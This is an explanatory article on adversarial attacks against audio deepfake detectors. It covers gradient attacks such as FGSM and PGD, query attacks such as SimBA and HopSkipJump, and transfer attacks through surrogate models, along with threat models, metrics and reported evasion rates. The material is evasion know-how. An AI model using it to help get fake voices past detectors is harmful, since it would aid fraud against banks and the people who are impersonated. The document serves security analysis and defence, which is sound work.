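# Attacking audio deepfake detectors without their weights: transfer attacks, black-box attacks and what the attacker is assumed to know

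## How audio deepfake detectors work and how small perturbations fool them

An audio deepfake is speech that software has generated or altered so that it passes for a recording of a real person. Text-to-speech systems read out any text in a chosen voice, and voice conversion systems make a recording of one speaker sound like another. An audio deepfake detector is a model that scores how likely a recording is to be fake. Research on detectors grew out of automatic speaker verification, which lets a bank check a caller's identity by voice. Older papers call a detector a "countermeasure" or a "synthetic speech detector".

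Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. An attacker who can work out how a neural network's output depends on its input can often reverse its classification with a change that a listener would hardly notice. The simplest attacks assume that the attacker has the detector's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker without them has to compute the change on another model or learn from the detector's outputs.

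### From recording to verdict

A detector's software standardises each recording before the model receives it. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022) lists the usual steps: resample the file to 16 kHz mono, remove silences longer than 0.2 seconds, then trim the remainder to about four seconds, or repeat it to fill that length if it is shorter. A nine-second fake voice message in stereo therefore becomes a row of roughly 64,000 numbers, with 16,000 for each second of audio.

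Input length varies between systems. For *Speech DF Arena*, a public leaderboard for detectors, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran most models on four-second inputs, but for three models they padded clips to the length of the longest in each batch. *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses clips of just under three seconds.

The front end then turns the waveform into features. A spectrogram front end cuts the audio into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. To compute linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC), the front end also sums these strengths within frequency bands of equal width, takes logarithms, and compresses the result with a cosine transform. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) differ only in the bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in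 human hearing. With the LFCC settings of Kawa and colleagues, four seconds of audio become a grid of about 400 time steps by 80 coefficients, which a convolutional network can process much like an image. LCNN and SpecRNet, two small networks that recur in the attack literature, work this way and have fewer than half a million weights each.

Raw-waveform models, such as RawNet2, its successor RawNet3, and AASIST, skip the fixed features. RawNet2 passes the 64,000 numbers through band-pass filters that it tunes during training. AASIST uses a graph attention network to relate cues across time and frequency, and has only about 0.3 million weights.

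A third type of detector uses a general-purpose speech encoder as its front end, such as wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual successor XLS-R, or WavLM. These encoders are networks, often with around 300 million weights, that have learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. The developer adds a small classifier on top and trains it on real and fake speech, sometimes adjusting the encoder as well.

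Whatever the type, the classifier reduces the features to one score. Here the score runs from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any recording that scores above it.

### The public datasets and the leading detectors

Researchers train and test on a fairly short list of public datasets.

- ASVspoof 2019 is the third edition of a community challenge series. According to *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks*, its logical access (LA) part has 2,580 real and 22,800 fake clips for training, with fakes from six generators, and an evaluation set with fakes from thirteen.
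- ASVspoof 2021 is for evaluation only, so entrants trained on the 2019 data. As *Spooftral* (2026) describes it, the LA part passes speech through telephone codecs and the deepfake (DF) part through media formats such as MP3.
- ASVspoof 5 has roughly 2,000 speakers and 32 attack algorithms, by the count in *ASVspoof 5* (2025), the corpus paper. It is also the first edition with adversarial attacks, as Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explained when they launched it.
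- WaveFake contains about 118,000 fake clips in English and Japanese from six neural vocoders (networks that produce a waveform from acoustic features), according to the inventory in Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Teffic-Audio*.
- In-the-Wild collects deepfakes of celebrities and other public figures from social media and video platforms.
- FakeAVCeleb pairs fake voices with fake video. Audio researchers use the sound.

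A good score on one of these sets is a poor predictor of the score on another. In the comparison by Dowerah and colleagues, AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.82% on ASVspoof 2019 and 43.00% on In-the-Wild. A lower EER is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. A detector built on XLS-R scored 0.23% and 7.45% on the same two sets. Both detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, as were all but one of the open-source systems on the leaderboard.

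Detectors with pretrained encoders lead by a large margin in 2025 and 2026. In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) kept 20 encoders fixed and trained the same simple classifier on each, using ASVspoof 2019. The average error rate over eight test sets was 17.4% for XLS-R, 20.6% for WavLM Large, and 46.5% for a baseline with plain spectral features. Using a single threshold across 14 test sets, Lin and colleagues report an error rate of 1.454% for their own encoder-based system and 15.668% for AASIST, which they trained with the same recipe.

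The system's developers reported that last figure, and their training data included the official training portions of some of the benchmarks. The training recipe also accounts for much of the result, since the same encoder scored 7.159% when they merged the deepfake datasets and sampled at random. The encoder still seems to matter a good deal when the recipe is held constant.

None of these averages measures security against a deliberate attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's report on its own product, concedes that an audio benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

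### Perturbations as an optimisation problem

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, chosen to make the detector wrong. Let $x$ be the waveform, $D(x)$ the detector's score and $y$ the true label, which is 1 for a fake. Let $J$ be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the score moves away from the true label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, with one number per audio sample, that solves

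$$\max_{\delta}\; J(D(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

An attack on a fake succeeds if $D(x+\delta)$ falls below the threshold. The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon$, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ determines what it limits. The $L_\infty$ norm limits the largest change to any single sample. The $L_2$ norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one sample leaves less of the budget for the others.

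Neither norm measures what people hear, so Kawa and colleagues had ten volunteers rate attacked clips. They set their weakest attack at a level where the distortion was imperceptible, then added two stronger settings where slight background noise could become audible.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem approximately in one step. The gradient $g = \nabla_x J$ gives, for each audio sample, the rate at which a small change there raises the loss. For small changes,

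$$J(D(x+\delta),y) \approx J(D(x),y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. This gives the formula

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(D(x),y)\big).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. For a four-second clip, that sum has about 64,000 terms, so tiny changes to each sample can shift the score substantially.

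The approximation holds only near $x$, however, and one full-sized step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(D(x_n),y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ brings the result back within the budget $\varepsilon$. For $L_\infty$, it clips each sample to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The $L_2$ version steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) runs the same loop starting from the unaltered recording, whereas PGD often starts from a random point nearby.

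Both methods need the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which software computes by backpropagation, applying the chain rule from the loss back through the classifier and the front end to the waveform. This calculation uses the weights of every layer in that chain, so an attacker without the weights cannot compute the exact gradient. Samples that preprocessing discards, through silence removal or trimming, have no effect on the score, so their gradient is zero. Cruder manipulations such as pitch shifting, filtering and added noise need no gradient. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tests these alongside FGSM and PGD.

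Gradient attacks are severe when the attacker has full access to the detector. In Kawa and colleagues' 2022 experiments, $L_2$ PGD at its strongest setting raised SpecRNet's EER from 0.0258 to 0.9905 and LCNN's from 0.0227 to 0.9791. RawNet3 was less affected, with its EER rising from 0.0180 to 0.5499. FGSM became weaker against LCNN as the perturbation budget grew, with EER falling from 0.8126 at the smallest budget to 0.7072 at the largest. This is consistent with overshooting, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

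Later work had similar results with other networks. *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports EERs above 99% for one spectrogram detector, ResNet, and above 70% for another, SENet. It also reports that perturbing the waveform directly was at least as effective as perturbing the spectrogram, which the attacker must then convert back to audio. The waveform attack had about three times the signal-to-noise ratio, so it should be harder to hear.

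Neither study attacked a detector with a pretrained encoder, the type that now performs best. *ASVspoof 5* (2026), the organisers' account of results from 53 teams, provides some evidence that newer systems are also vulnerable, as it finds that performance degrades under adversarial attacks.

### Equal error rate

A detector can flag a real recording, which is a false alarm, or let a fake through, which is a miss. Raising the threshold for flagging a recording produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate.

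Take five real recordings and five fakes, with an operating threshold of 0.50. The numbers are invented.

| Recordings | Scores | EER against the real recordings | Attack success rate at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | – | – |
| Fakes before any attack | 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.20 | – |
| Fakes after attack A | 0.40, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.20 | 4 of 4 |
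| Fakes after attack B | 0.35, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 of 4 |

Before any attack, a threshold of 0.50 produces one false alarm (the real recording at 0.60) and one miss (the fake at 0.40). Both error rates are one in five, so the EER is 0.20. After attack B, the two rates are equal at a threshold of about 0.12. Three of the five real recordings score above it and three of the five fakes score below it, so the EER is 0.60.

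Random scores give an EER of about 0.5. A higher EER means that fakes tend to score as more real than real recordings do, so inverting the detector's verdicts would make them more accurate. An attack can cause this by pushing the scores of fakes towards "real" until they pass those of genuine recordings. At an EER of 1, every fake scores as more real than every real recording.

However, an EER can exceed 50% without an attack. Ali and colleagues measured 57.0% for wav2vec 2.0 Base on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes that had circulated online, with no adversary involved. An EER measured under attack therefore means little without the clean EER on the same recordings.

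The EER also depends on which recordings the experimenter alters. Kawa and colleagues attacked their full test set, including real recordings, and *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks* also perturbs a whole evaluation set. Pushing real recordings towards "fake" while pushing fakes towards "real" raises the EER faster than attacking the fakes alone, but a fraudster who wants one fake to pass controls only that fake.

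### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of fakes the detector caught before the attack that pass as real after it. With a fixed threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{fakes with } D(x)\ge\tau \text{ and } D(x+\delta)<\tau\}}{\#\{\text{fakes with } D(x)\ge\tau\}} .$$

Papers often shorten it to ASR, which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) uses the abbreviation in both senses.

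Attacks A and B in the table have the same attack success rate, but B has three times the EER, so one measure can't be converted into the other. In attack A, the four fakes that the detector had caught all now score just under 0.50, which makes the success rate 100%. The EER is unchanged because its calculation chooses a new threshold after the attack, and 0.42 separates the recordings as well as 0.50 did before. An operator would have to know that the attack was under way to make the same correction.

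Other measures fall between these two. *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports a misclassification rate, the share of all altered recordings that the detector labels wrongly. This includes real recordings that the attack made look fake and fakes that the detector would have missed without the attack. The paper also reports balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed on clean validation data, which is closer to what an operator would experience. SpecRNet's EER of 0.9905 is therefore not enough on its own to work out what share of fakes would have passed at the threshold in use before the attack. That share could be higher or lower than 99%.

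## What the attacker knows and what the attacker can ask

Without the detector's weights, an attacker's options depend on what the attacker knows about how the detector was built and on what the detector returns for a submitted recording. Papers often conflate the two.

An attacker's knowledge can include the detector's weights, architecture, training datasets, preprocessing operations, and the exact parameters of those operations. For example, an attacker might know that the detector removes silences (an operation) but not that it removes those longer than 0.2 seconds (a parameter). The attacker's access depends on whether the detector returns a score, only a label (real or fake), or nothing.

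An attacker can know how a detector works but be unable to query it, or the reverse. A forensic laboratory might run a detector with a public design and public training data on a computer that no outsider can reach. A company might keep every detail of its detector secret and still offer a web page that scores any file a visitor uploads.

| | White-box attacker | Transfer attacker | Query attacker |
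|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | known | unknown | unknown |
| Architecture | known | guessed | not needed |
| Preprocessing operations | known | known | not needed |
| Exact preprocessing parameters | known | not necessarily known | not needed |
| Training datasets | not needed | known | not needed |
| Scores from the target | yes, from a private copy | no | in some attacks |
| Labels from the target | yes, from a private copy | no | yes |
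| Trial submissions to the target | none | none | often hundreds or thousands |

The white-box attacker can do everything the other two can, because someone with a working copy of the target can query it in private. The transfer attacker and the query attacker can't be ranked this way, because which one is better placed depends on the target. The transfer attacker can train a close imitation of the laboratory's detector, which the query attacker can't query. The query attacker can start querying the company's detector at once, whereas the transfer attacker may guess badly when imitating it.

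The query attacker can ignore preprocessing because the target preprocesses every submitted file before scoring it. If the target cuts out a silence, changes to that silence don't change the score, so the attacker drops them. A transfer attacker gets no such feedback and has to reproduce the preprocessing on the surrogate.

"No answers" is not strictly true, since a fraudster eventually learns whether the fake got through. *MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its transfer attacker as one who does not use the target's outputs while constructing the attack. By that definition, someone who prepares ten versions of a fake on surrogates and submits them one at a time until one passes is a query attacker limited to ten queries.

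### The scenario of Kawa, Plata and Syga

Kawa and colleagues argued in 2022 that transfer attacks were a realistic threat to audio deepfake detectors. The field was young, with few datasets and architectures, and some networks, such as LCNN, were so widely used that an attacker could reasonably guess that a target used one of them. Preprocessing usually amounted to resampling and standardising the length. An attacker could therefore reconstruct much of a target from published papers, train a surrogate, and compute the perturbation on that. In their experiments, this was less effective than a white-box attack but could still raise error rates considerably.

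It is harder to say exactly what this attacker knows, because the paper contains three versions of the assumption. In the introduction, Kawa and colleagues write that surrogate and target share only common preprocessing operations, so the attacker "does not need to know the targeted preprocessing pipeline". In their section on transfer attacks, the attacker lacks the exact parameters but knows the preprocessing operations and the datasets. The two statements are compatible if "pipeline" means the operations together with all their settings, and if the attacker guesses the operations correctly.

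The experiment gives the attacker more than either statement does. Kawa and colleagues describe a single pool of recordings from ASVspoof 2021, FakeAVCeleb and WaveFake, split once into training, validation and test sets, and a single preprocessing procedure. They report that the transfer runs differed from the white-box runs only in the models, so the surrogate and target were apparently trained on the same recordings with the same preprocessing.

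An attacker who knew only the names of the datasets would have had less than this. The researchers drew the 50,000 fakes in the training set at random from a pool of 702,269. If an attacker drew another 50,000 from the same pool, and both draws were uniform, the two sets would share about 7% of their fakes, or roughly 3,600 recordings. They would share about 83% of their real recordings, because the training split took ten twelfths of the 41,217 available. The attacker would also have to guess that the developer had combined only these three datasets. The experiment varied only the models, so it can't show how much any of this matters.

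Later papers are more explicit. Zheng and colleagues also train their surrogate on the target's own training set and acknowledge that this favours the attacker.

*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors of synthetic singing and assumes an attacker who does not know the target's architecture, training data or threshold. The attacker has only public speech encoders and public speech or singing datasets. The surrogates and the targets have different classifiers and training splits. However, the targets were trained on data from CtrSVDD, a public benchmark of synthetic singing that anyone in the field would try first, even without knowing the training data.

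### A query attack step by step

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) needs a target that returns a score. The attacker starts with a fake clip $x$ and a perturbation $\delta = 0$, and reads the target's score $D(x)$, where 1 means fake. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Pick a few audio samples at random and build a small change $r$ that moves each of them up or down by a fixed step.
2. Submit $x+\delta+r$. If the score is lower than the best so far, add $r$ to $\delta$ and go to the next round.
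3. Otherwise submit $x+\delta-r$, the same change with the opposite sign. Keep it if the score falls, and discard $r$ if it does not.

Like FGSM, the attack relies on the score responding almost linearly to small changes. Unless the effects of the changes to individual audio samples nearly cancel out, either adding or subtracting a random perturbation lowers the score, and the attacker needs only one or two queries to find out which. A white-box attacker can use the weights to compute how to change every sample at once. Without the weights, the attacker needs a long series of queries, and continues until the fake passes as real or the queries run out.

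In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues at Duke University and Google tested SimBA on four open-source detectors: AASIST, its smaller version AASIST-L, RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST (RawNet2 with a graph attention network). They trained all four from scratch on the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set. Without an attack, the detectors' EERs on that dataset's test set ranged from 0.83% for AASIST to 4.88% for RawNet2. The researchers then attacked 100 random clips each from the ASVspoof 2019 test set, WaveFake and In-the-Wild.

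On the ASVspoof clips, SimBA got almost every fake past RawNet2 and about 60% past each of the other three detectors. On WaveFake and In-the-Wild, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against all four. White-box PGD succeeded 60% to 100% of the time on the ASVspoof clips, depending on the step size, and almost always reached 100% on the other two sets. Lacking the weights therefore reduced this attacker's success rate less than one might expect, at least against small detectors that return a score.

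The figures above 90% should be discounted somewhat. Liu and colleagues count the share of attacked clips that pass as real, and they do not say whether they excluded fakes that the detector already missed before the attack. This hardly matters on the ASVspoof test set, because the detectors miss few fakes there. It could matter a great deal on In-the-Wild, where AASIST did little better than guessing in Dowerah and colleagues' leaderboard. The 60% on ASVspoof is more informative, although with 100 clips the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way.

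The published listener ratings for SimBA match those for another attack, an iterative form of FGSM, in every cell of the table, which looks like a copying error. The main evidence that the SimBA clips still sounded acceptable is therefore ViSQOL, an objective quality measure.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't query the target, a setting they call "agnostic". They took recordings that had fooled one of the four detectors, tested them on the other three, and concluded that such attackers still have a "reasonable chance" of getting through. On the ASVspoof clips, perturbations from SimBA transferred much better than those from white-box attacks. The researchers suggest this is because SimBA tends to make larger changes and because the detectors have similar decision boundaries on data like their training data. On WaveFake, RawNet2 was extremely vulnerable whichever attack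 they used, but the same result would appear if RawNet2 missed most WaveFake fakes without any attack.

All four detectors were trained on the same ASVspoof training set and take the raw waveform as input, so the attacker knows something about the target, although the name suggests otherwise. In the terms of the table above, this is a transfer attacker who has guessed the training data correctly. When SimBA generated the perturbation, the attacker queried only the surrogate, which they could do freely and without anyone else seeing.

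### Attacks that need only a label

An operator can hide the score and return only "real" or "fake". SimBA then fails, because most small changes leave the label unchanged and the attacker learns nothing from them. HopSkipJump, an attack from 2020, works with the label alone. It starts with audio that the target already labels as real and moves it step by step towards the attacker's fake, checking that the label holds. The attacker has a successful evasion almost immediately and uses the remaining queries to make it sound like the intended fake.

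Zheng and colleagues ran this attack, as well as a transfer attack and a white-box attack, on their detector, TruMix. It sorts recordings into eight classes according to whether the speech and the background sound are real, synthetic or absent. The attacker wants a recording with some synthetic part to be classified as entirely real. A recording can get that label and still be unusable as a fake, so the researchers also counted "valid" evasions. These had to keep at least roughly 80% of the words, as transcribed by a speech recogniser, and a similar degree of speaker similarity, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB.

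| Attack on TruMix | Reached the "real" label | Valid evasions |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, 100 queries per recording | 100.00% | 0.13% |
| HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 100.00% | 5.25% |
| HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries | 99.80% | 9.75% |
| Transfer, PGD on a surrogate | 12.58% | 1.13% |
| White-box, PGD with the same perturbation budget | 95.38% | 26.63% |

The query attack's lead over even the white-box attack on the first measure is misleading, because after 100 queries the average signal-to-noise ratio was −1.17 dB, so the distortion was stronger than the recording itself. On the second measure, the transfer attack did better than the query attack with 100 queries but worse than the query attack with 1,000.

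Which attack succeeds more often also depends on the type of fake. When real speech had a synthetic background, the attack with 5,000 queries produced valid evasions 23.50% of the time, compared with 0.75% for the transfer attack. For synthetic speech with no background, the ordinary audio deepfake, the transfer attack did better, at 2.00% compared with 0.50%. This second comparison is fragile because it rests on few successes, about 20 recordings in 1,000 for the transfer attack and two or three in 500 for the query attack. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their surrogate, built on the speech encoder WavLM, used the same speech cues as TruMix but not the same background cues.

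The valid-evasion rates are probably all too low. The smallest white-box perturbation gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, and Zheng and colleagues regard anything above 30 dB as minor distortion. Yet the speech recogniser preserved only about 61% of the content on average. It probably made many of the same errors on the recordings before any attack, and if so, the test rejected fakes that a listener would have understood.

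Other query attacks change only part of the audio. Kamel and colleagues report that SiFDetectCracker (Hai and colleagues, 2023) succeeded more than 80% of the time by altering only the stretches without speech, such as pauses and background noise. They describe it as tailored to silence and needing many queries. A detector that removes long silences in preprocessing would discard part of what this attack changes. Kamel and colleagues also list SMIA, a black-box method from 2025 that edits frequency regions people can't hear. It got past speaker verification and a detector together in 82% of attempts, but lossy compression may undo its changes.

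An attacker can also use queries to choose among everyday audio effects. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a tool that the company Resemble AI uses to test its own production detector. The tool searches through sequences of codecs, added noise, reverberation, dynamic-range compression and simulated internet calls, first exhaustively and then with a learning agent that looks for longer chains. Müller and colleagues report that specific chains reliably flip the detector's verdict while the speech stays intelligible and the speaker recognisable. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the vendor can query its detector without limit, but it is still evidence that a production detector can be vulnerable to a search that uses no gradients.

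The search matters because the same effect can help against one detector and backfire against another. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, adding the echo of a large room to the speech raised the share of fakes that TruMix missed from 4.70% to 22.40%. The same echo lowered the share missed by Nes2Net-X, a detector built on XLS-R, from 30.30% to 16.00%. Random combinations of effects raised the two shares only slightly, to 6.10% and 34.50%. An attacker who gets no answers from the target would not know which room to simulate, and could only try the effects on a surrogate and hope that the target reacts the same way.

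### Queries that label training data for a surrogate

Queries can also replace knowledge of the training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced this hybrid of query and transfer attacks for image classifiers. The attacker submits a small set of inputs, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, to the target for labeling and trains a surrogate on the results. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to create new inputs in the directions where its output changes fastest, has the target label them, and retrains the surrogate. After repeating this cycle, the attacker carries out an ordinary transfer attack by computing perturbations on the finished surrogate and submitting the perturbed inputs to the target.

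Papernot and colleagues tried this on classifiers they trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, the Amazon classifier 96.19% and the Google classifier 88.94%.

The set of inputs doubles with each round, so $n$ starting inputs and $\rho$ rounds cost $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces this by letting the set double for only the first $\sigma$ rounds and then adding a fixed number $\kappa$ of randomly chosen new inputs per round, for a total of

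$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho-\sigma).$$

With 100 starting inputs and six rounds, the full version takes 6,400 queries. If the attacker stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 inputs in each of the other three, the total is 2,000. These settings are invented for illustration. SimBA and HopSkipJump need separate queries for every recording, so at 5,000 queries per fake, 100 fakes take 500,000. The hybrid attacker makes one set of queries and can then attack any number of fakes on the surrogate without querying again.

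SiFMimicEvader (2025), also by Hai and colleagues, applies this approach to audio. It trains a "mimic" detector to approximate the target's behaviour and computes the perturbation on the mimic. Kamel and colleagues give its success rate as over 90% against detectors such as RawNet2 and AASIST, but note that performance can vary when the target's architecture is very different from the mimic's.

Papernot and colleagues developed their method because they thought most attackers could not collect a large labelled training set independently. This is less of an obstacle with audio deepfakes, because a transfer attacker can simply download many thousands of labelled recordings from ASVspoof, WaveFake and In-the-Wild.

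### What rate limits and logs change

White-box and transfer attacks run on the attacker's own computer. The target's operator receives a single upload or call that looks like any other, so limiting submissions has no effect and the log contains nothing suspicious until someone discovers the fake.

A query attack is much easier to detect. SimBA and HopSkipJump submit long series of nearly identical files, which an operator who compares uploads could notice. Papernot and colleagues warned that a large number of queries makes the attacker easy to detect. Query limits also make the attack less effective. If TruMix's operator had allowed only 100 queries per recording, the attacker in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues would have achieved 0.13% valid evasions, compared with 9.75% at 5,000. An attacker with several accounts could spread the queries across them, so a limit per account would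 reduce evasions by less than this.

Query limits affect the hybrid attacker differently because it requests labels for varied inputs, which need not look like repeated attempts on one file, and it can collect those labels slowly over weeks. Once the surrogate is good enough, tightening the limit no longer helps. Liu and colleagues recommend rate limiting against query attacks, and Liao and colleagues cite hidden scores and rate limits as a reason to study transfer attacks.

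### How realistic the assumed knowledge is

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and covered AI of all kinds, so its results are not specific to audio detectors. They also recruited participants through social media and personal contacts. Even with these limits, the survey allows a rough check on the assumptions in the table.

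Only 7.7% of respondents said their model was publicly available, and only 4.1% reported the combination of access that a white-box evasion attack needs. The conditions for an attack without the model held for 34.6% of respondents.

The most common arrangement, at 32.8% of systems, let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, which also stops transfer attacks, since a fake has to reach the detector to fool it. A further 7.4% accepted inputs but returned nothing, which rules out query attacks but still allows transfer attacks.

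Respondents who allowed queries tended to allow either very few or an unlimited number. About 16% set the limit below 100 and about the same share had no limit, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the eleven query attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed a number in that range. In the TruMix experiment, the query attack was nearly useless at 100 queries and much stronger at 5,000, so its threat to a given system depends heavily on whether the operator sets a low limit or none.

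The least plausible assumption about a transfer attacker is that they know the training data. In the survey, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. An attacker may still be able to guess inaccessible data if it came from public sources. However, among respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no public data, and only about 17% took more than half of it from public sources. The front end may be easier to guess, because 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models. For an audio detector, the third-party model would often be one of a handful of public speech encoders. Liao and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the front end.

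There is little direct evidence about commercial audio detectors. Liao and colleagues assume rather than show that deployed singing detectors are usually proprietary. Kamel and colleagues found little peer-reviewed documentation of voice authentication systems in production, since banks and contact centres rarely publish internal audits. Kawa and colleagues' scenario fits open-source detectors well, because developers of these detectors publish the architecture and mostly train on ASVspoof 2019. A company that trains on its own recordings probably still resamples to 16 kHz and may well use a public encoder, but a list of public datasets would cover only part of its training data.

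Grosse and colleagues call for studies of transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor the data, a stricter condition than Kawa and colleagues set. An experiment in which surrogate and target share a training set probably overstates what an outsider could do to a detector with private data. Its success rate is still not an upper limit, because success also depends on the attack method. Liao and colleagues report that their method raised the average attack success rate on unseen singing deepfake detectors by more than 13 percentage points over earlier methods. An attacker with the same knowledge and a better algorithm may therefore fool a detector that resists plain PGD from a surrogate.

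## How an attack on a surrogate carries over to the target

A transfer attacker trains a surrogate detector on public data, computes a perturbation that makes the surrogate score a fake as real, and submits the altered fake to the target without further changes.

The attacker does not use the target detector until the last step. The attack can still succeed because detectors that perform the same task tend to respond to some of the same changes in a recording.

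### How closely the two gradients must agree

Let $f$ be the target's margin, meaning its raw score minus the threshold, both on the scale the network uses before it squashes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The target flags a fake $x$ as long as $f(x)>0$. Let $g=\nabla f(x)$ be the gradient of this margin and $\hat g$ the corresponding gradient of the surrogate. The transfer attacker can compute $\hat g$ but not $g$, and so takes the step of length $\varepsilon$ that lowers the surrogate's score fastest:

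$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

For a small step, the target's margin becomes

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+g\cdot\delta = f(x)-\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The fake passes if $\varepsilon\|g\|_2\cos\theta$ exceeds $f(x)$.

Suppose the margin is 2, the target's gradient has norm 10 and the budget is 0.5. A white-box attacker steps along the target's gradient, so the cosine is 1 and the margin falls by 5. A transfer attacker steps along the surrogate's gradient and needs the margin to fall by only 2, so the cosine between the two gradients must be at least 0.4, an angle of at most about 66 degrees. The attack can therefore transfer even when the gradients point in quite different directions.

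Still, a cosine of 0.4 is far larger than chance would produce. A four-second clip has 64,000 audio samples, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.004, positive or negative. Random noise of the same magnitude would move the margin by about 0.02.

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so under this approximation it doesn't matter how easy the surrogate is to fool. The cosine is the same whichever detector serves as the surrogate. If an attack transfers better from A to B than from B to A, the cause must be something else, such as the targets' margins, the size of their gradients, or curvature that the approximation ignores.

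FGSM changes every audio sample by the same amount, so its effect on the target depends on the signs of the two gradients rather than the angle between them. If the samples where the signs agree account for a share $a$ of $\sum_i|g_i|$, the target's margin falls by $(2a-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. At $a=0.7$ the transfer attack has 40% of the white-box effect, and at $a=0.5$ it has none.

### What makes a good surrogate

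*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same relation for the loss and tests it on handwritten digits and Android malware. The attacker knows the input features, can't query the target, and trains a surrogate on separate data from the same source. In the digit experiments, the target and surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each.

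When the surrogate's and target's gradients pointed in more similar directions, the transfer attack achieved a larger share of the white-box attack's error. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it.

The size of the target's gradient also mattered, as the formula predicts. Strong regularisation, which penalises a model for fitting its training data too closely, made this gradient smaller and the target harder to fool.

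Transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run that the target does not share. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, simpler, strongly regularised surrogates had steadier losses, and their perturbations transferred better on average. The researchers caution that comparing models by complexity in this way is valid only when the models use the same learning algorithm. They also tested no audio, and their neural networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of at most 200 neurons.

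### Transfer between LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3

Research on adversarial attacks against spoofing detectors goes back at least to 2019, when Liu, Wu, Lee and Meng published *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*. In 2022, Kawa and colleagues called the existing work on these attacks limited and believed that nobody had yet studied them on audio deepfake detectors. They trained LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3 and attacked each one both directly and using the other two as surrogates.

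They used FGSM, the $L_2$ version of PGD, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which searches for the smallest change that moves a recording across the detector's decision boundary. They ran each attack at three strengths, and the table gives the average EER over the nine runs.

| Target | Clean EER | White-box | LCNN as surrogate | SpecRNet as surrogate | RawNet3 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
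| LCNN | 0.0227 | 0.7870 | – | 0.2001 | 0.0566 |
| SpecRNet | 0.0258 | 0.8799 | 0.3236 | – | 0.1051 |
| RawNet3 | 0.0180 | 0.4860 | 0.0951 | 0.0614 | – |

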